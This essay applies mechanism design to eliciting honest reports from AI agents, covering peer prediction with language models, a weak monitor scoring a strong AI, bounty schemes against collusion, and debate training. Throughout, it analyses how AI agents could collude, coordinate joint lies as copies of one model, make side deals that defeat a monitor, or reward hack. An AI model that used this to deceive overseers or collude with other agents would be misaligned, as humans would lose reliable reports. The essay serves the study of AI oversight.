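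No other finite set of messages would do better, as long as the rewards depend only on what the agents report and do. Each agent likes approval just as much whatever it has seen. Like the engineers who cared only about their fees, the agents therefore always have an equilibrium in which they ignore their signals. Whitmeyer's payments and the correlated-equilibrium mechanism don't solve the problem, because both work only when agents' preferences depend on the facts.

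The human can eliminate the extra equilibria if she sometimes finds out later whether a program was sound. She can then score each agent's beliefs about that instead of its beliefs about the other agent's report. Reporting H earns 7/9 if the program was sound and 1/9 if it was faulty, while reporting L earns −1 if it was sound and 1 if it was faulty. Whichever signal an agent has seen, honesty earns it 8/9 more on average than lying, whatever the other agent does. If she can check only 1% of programs, she can multiply those scores by 100. The extra equilibria are therefore most dangerous for questions whose answers she never learns.

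### When the agents care about the answer

If the agents' preferences depend on the facts, Bergemann and colleagues do get a unique equilibrium. Suppose two agents each set a budget for a project, and both know the right figure, θ. Agent 1 wants to exceed it by b, and agent 2 wants to fall below it by b. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between its budget and its target. The human knows that the biases are opposite but not how large they are. She fines each agent 49.5 times the square of the gap between the two budgets. The only Nash equilibrium is for agent 1 to choose θ + b/100 and agent 2 θ − b/100.

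With the fine alone, the agents could agree on any figure. They end up near θ because each still prefers its own target, and the targets lie equally far from θ on opposite sides. A large enough fine brings both budgets as close to θ as the human wants. The general result covers any known relation between the agents' biases in which one falls as the other rises and both are zero at the same point. Each agent has only one best reply, so the equilibrium is also undominated, and the mechanism works under both theories of behaviour, up to a small error.

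The method depends on the agents having opposed biases. If both agents want to overspend by b, they both choose θ + b, the gap between their choices is zero, and neither pays a fine. Two copies of the same model would probably have the same bias.

Another result concerns a weak AI that monitors a strong one. The right action is a number θ between 0 and 1, which only the strong AI sees, and the strong AI wants to exceed it by b. The monitor can detect b, perhaps by reading the strong AI's reasoning, but it has a bias w of its own. If the monitor could set any reward, it would steer the strong AI to θ + w. The human therefore gives the monitor a menu with one reward schedule for each possible value of b. The schedule for a bias of 0.3 subtracts 0.6 from the strong AI's reward per unit of action, which exactly cancels that bias. Each schedule also includes rewards for two extreme actions, such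 as 1.8 and −0.8. The strong AI is tempted to take these actions only if the monitor has misreported b.

Suppose b is 0.3 and w is 0.1. If the monitor picks the correct schedule, the strong AI chooses θ, and the monitor's squared error, measured from its own target, is 0.01. If the monitor picks the schedule for 0.2, the strong AI's choice matches the monitor's target when θ is below 0.9. But when θ is above 0.9, the strong AI jumps to 1.8, which raises the monitor's average squared error to about 0.056. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the correct schedule is the monitor's only best choice whenever its bias lies within a known bound. The strong AI's reply is also unique, apart from cases with probability zero. The human doesn't have to reward the monitor, because the monitor cares about the action itself.

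She does need the other AI to read the strong AI accurately. If its estimate of b is off by 0.01, her average squared error is only about 0.007. If it is off by 0.1, the extreme actions raise her error to about 0.081, hardly better than the 0.083 she would get by ignoring both AIs and always choosing 1/2.

She also needs the two AIs to be unable to make a deal. If the strong AI could bind itself never to take the extreme actions, the monitor would gain by choosing the schedule for 0.2, and the strong AI would gain by paying a lower charge. People struggle to make such promises credible. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that AI systems may find it easier, for example by showing each other part of their code or their reasoning. The agenda therefore lists the right solution concept for AI agents as an open question.

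### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tried peer scoring on real language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, answer the same question. A third model, the expert, predicts Bob's answer with and without seeing Alice's. Alice's score is how much seeing her answer raises the log probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer. Nobody needs to know the correct answer, and the human doesn't need to know what each type of agent believes, because the expert supplies the predictions.

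They prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium that gives each of them at least as high a score as any other equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria. If every model always gives the same stock answer, nothing Alice writes can help the expert, so they all score zero and none can gain by changing alone. If all the models swap true and false in the same way, and the expert learns to expect it, their answers predict each other as well as honest ones would. They then score exactly the same as if they were honest, as did the two analysts who inverted their signals.

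The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, with an expert about a sixtieth of the model's size. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

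Small experts also did better at telling honest models from deceptive ones. When an expert with 360 million parameters scored two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one honest and one told to deceive, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions. When a 7-billion-parameter model scored two copies of itself, the honest copy scored higher on only 53%, close to chance. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what Alice wrote, and a misleading answer hurts its prediction more.

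The method is less reliable as a test of correctness. Average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

Qiu and colleagues didn't cover collusion in their theorems, but they ran a small test of it with four copies of the 8-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies outscored the honest ones once half the group was deceptive. With the 360-million-parameter expert, a deceptive copy would generally have gained by switching to honesty alone, even when three of the four were deceptive. Since no copy can gain by switching alone in an equilibrium, this suggests that the joint lie wasn't stable with the small expert. However, the copies lied because they were instructed to, so a group trained to find lies that score well together would be a harder test.

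### Paying agents to report each other

Another approach is to reward an agent for exposing collusion. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, survey proposals modelled on competition law, where the first member of a cartel to confess escapes punishment. AI versions include immunity for the first agent to report, bounties for agents that notice suspicious patterns in others, and separate agents whose only job is to find collusion.

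Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed a scheme of this type for robots and other agents that act in the physical world. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. The first agent to make a valid report of a plot wins the other plotters' deposits. To discourage false accusations, the scheme requires the reporter to put down a further deposit, which it loses if the accused agents don't go on to do what the report describes. Liu and colleagues report that the scheme suppressed collusion in simulations and in tests with physical agents. They also claim to prove that, with large enough deposits, reporting is always better than colluding, and that the game has a unique equilibrium in which collusion can't last.

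The proof doesn't establish this. It assumes that every agent that reports gets the full reward, even when all of them report, but the scheme pays only one. It also leaves out the option of simply behaving honestly. If every agent reports and none carries out the plot, the reports are invalid and the agents lose their deposits, so universal reporting isn't stable.

A version with two agents shows what can happen instead. Let D be the size of each deposit and g the gain to each agent if both collude, with g less than D. Suppose that colluding alone gains nothing, and that an agent that reports doesn't take part in the plot. Compared with honest work, an agent's payoffs are:

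| Own choice | Other colludes | Other reports | Other stays honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collude** | g | −D | 0 |
| **Report** | D | −D | −D |
| **Stay honest** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme rules out an equilibrium in which both agents always collude, because either would rather report, and both staying honest is an equilibrium. But there is another equilibrium in which each agent colludes with probability 1/2, reports with probability g/(2D) and otherwise stays honest, since all three choices then earn zero on average. Both agents collude in a quarter of cases, however large the deposits are. Doubling D only halves the chance that each agent reports, just as a larger fine in the software review only made agent 1 object less often.

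Plotters can also demand deposits from each other, which a member forfeits by reporting the plot. Liu and colleagues counter this by keeping the reporter anonymous. Anonymity can't work when only two agents are plotting, because the one that didn't report knows the other did.

Idowu and colleagues point out further problems. Agents could collect the rewards by taking turns to collude and report, or make false accusations that take a lot of resources to check. A developer could also reset or slightly alter an agent after a punishment so that it returns with a clean record. And an agent that has drifted into collusion during training may not know that there is anything to report.

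### Copies of one model

Nash equilibrium assumes that each agent takes the others' behaviour as given, but two copies of one model might not. Each could reason that the other will choose the same policy, and so choose the policy that gives them both the highest payoff. In the software review, that policy is to always report H, which gives each copy 7/9 instead of the 2/3 they get from honesty, and the human again learns nothing from the reports.

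This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either copy could earn 1 by switching to L alone, so a human who had checked only the Nash equilibria would have missed it. Maskin's original form of double implementation paired Nash with strong Nash equilibrium to rule out joint deviations like this. But if rewards depend only on the reports, no scoring table can make honesty strictly better for a pair that acts as one. Honest reports produce a mixture of HH, HL and LH. The pair's total reward for the mixture is an average of its total rewards for those combinations, so it can do at least as well by always sending the combination with the highest total reward.

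Copies can also mislead the human without any such reasoning. If they share a blind spot, they make the same mistakes, and peer scoring rewards answers that help predict each other. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents built on the same base model are more likely to settle on the same joint strategy without communicating. They cite a 2025 study by Keppo and others in which larger and more varied groups of language models colluded less. Using models from different developers therefore seems sensible, but it isn't clear how different the models have to be. UK AISI lists the exact meaning of "independent" models among its open problems.

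### What rewards do to a model

A fine deters Clara because she wants money, but a reward in training makes the behaviour that earned it more likely whether or not the model wants rewards. Bergemann and colleagues accept that the aims a model ends up with are often opaque. They offer several ways to understand its "preferences", including as mere shorthand for consistent behaviour, and note that measured preferences can change with the prompt.

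On that reading, an equilibrium is a point where training stops changing the model, and it guarantees little about a model that no longer receives the rewards. Very large rewards are also less useful than they seem in theory. The standard version of GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides rewards by their spread, so multiplying them all by 5,000 has no effect on training.

Permissions may be a more dependable incentive once a model is in use. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the theory to agents that work over a long period, whose behaviour can determine their later access to tools and computing power. An agent could want this access for many purposes, and the human can withhold it without knowing which purpose the agent has.

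### Will training find the honest equilibrium?

A mechanism can have the right equilibrium and still fail because the agents never learn to play it. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested this with a form of debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025. One model, the prover, defends an answer by splitting it into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover picks the claim where it predicts the estimator's error is largest, and the two models repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough to check. In theory, a dishonest prover loses on average against a well-calibrated estimator.

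Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages, with a stronger model checking the final claims. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a clear upward trend. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5, even though it could read the passage. The prover's average reward remained negative or close to zero.

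The paper's measurements show that the smallest prover hardly moved from its starting behaviour, so it probably never learned to play the game, although the paper describes the agents as collapsing into uninformative equilibria. The prover's claims often had little to do with the answer they were supposed to support, so checking them was a poor way to tell whether the answer was right. Guan and Hou say that the results don't refute this form of debate. Their models were small, the debates were short, and training the largest version for 120 steps took four days. Bergemann and colleagues cite a more successful 2026 study by Kenton and others, in which a second model criticised the first one's work before an AI judge set the reward. This reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted.

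When training works, the starting point can decide which equilibrium it reaches. Suppose two copies of a model learn the software review together, and each report becomes more common in proportion to how much more reward it earns, at the same rate for both signals. If the model starts out even slightly more likely to report L after seeing L than after seeing H, training leads to honesty. If it starts out less likely to do so, training leads to the equilibrium in which the human is right only 41% of the time.

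A language model that reads "L" as "I found a flaw" probably starts out inclined to report truthfully, which may partly explain why peer scoring worked better for Qiu and colleagues than the theory guarantees. Plain wording also made the beginners in Brown and colleagues' experiment more truthful. But this protection depends on the copies learning the same policy. Two agents that learn separately can still end up lying, with one always reporting H and the other always L, if they start close enough to that outcome.
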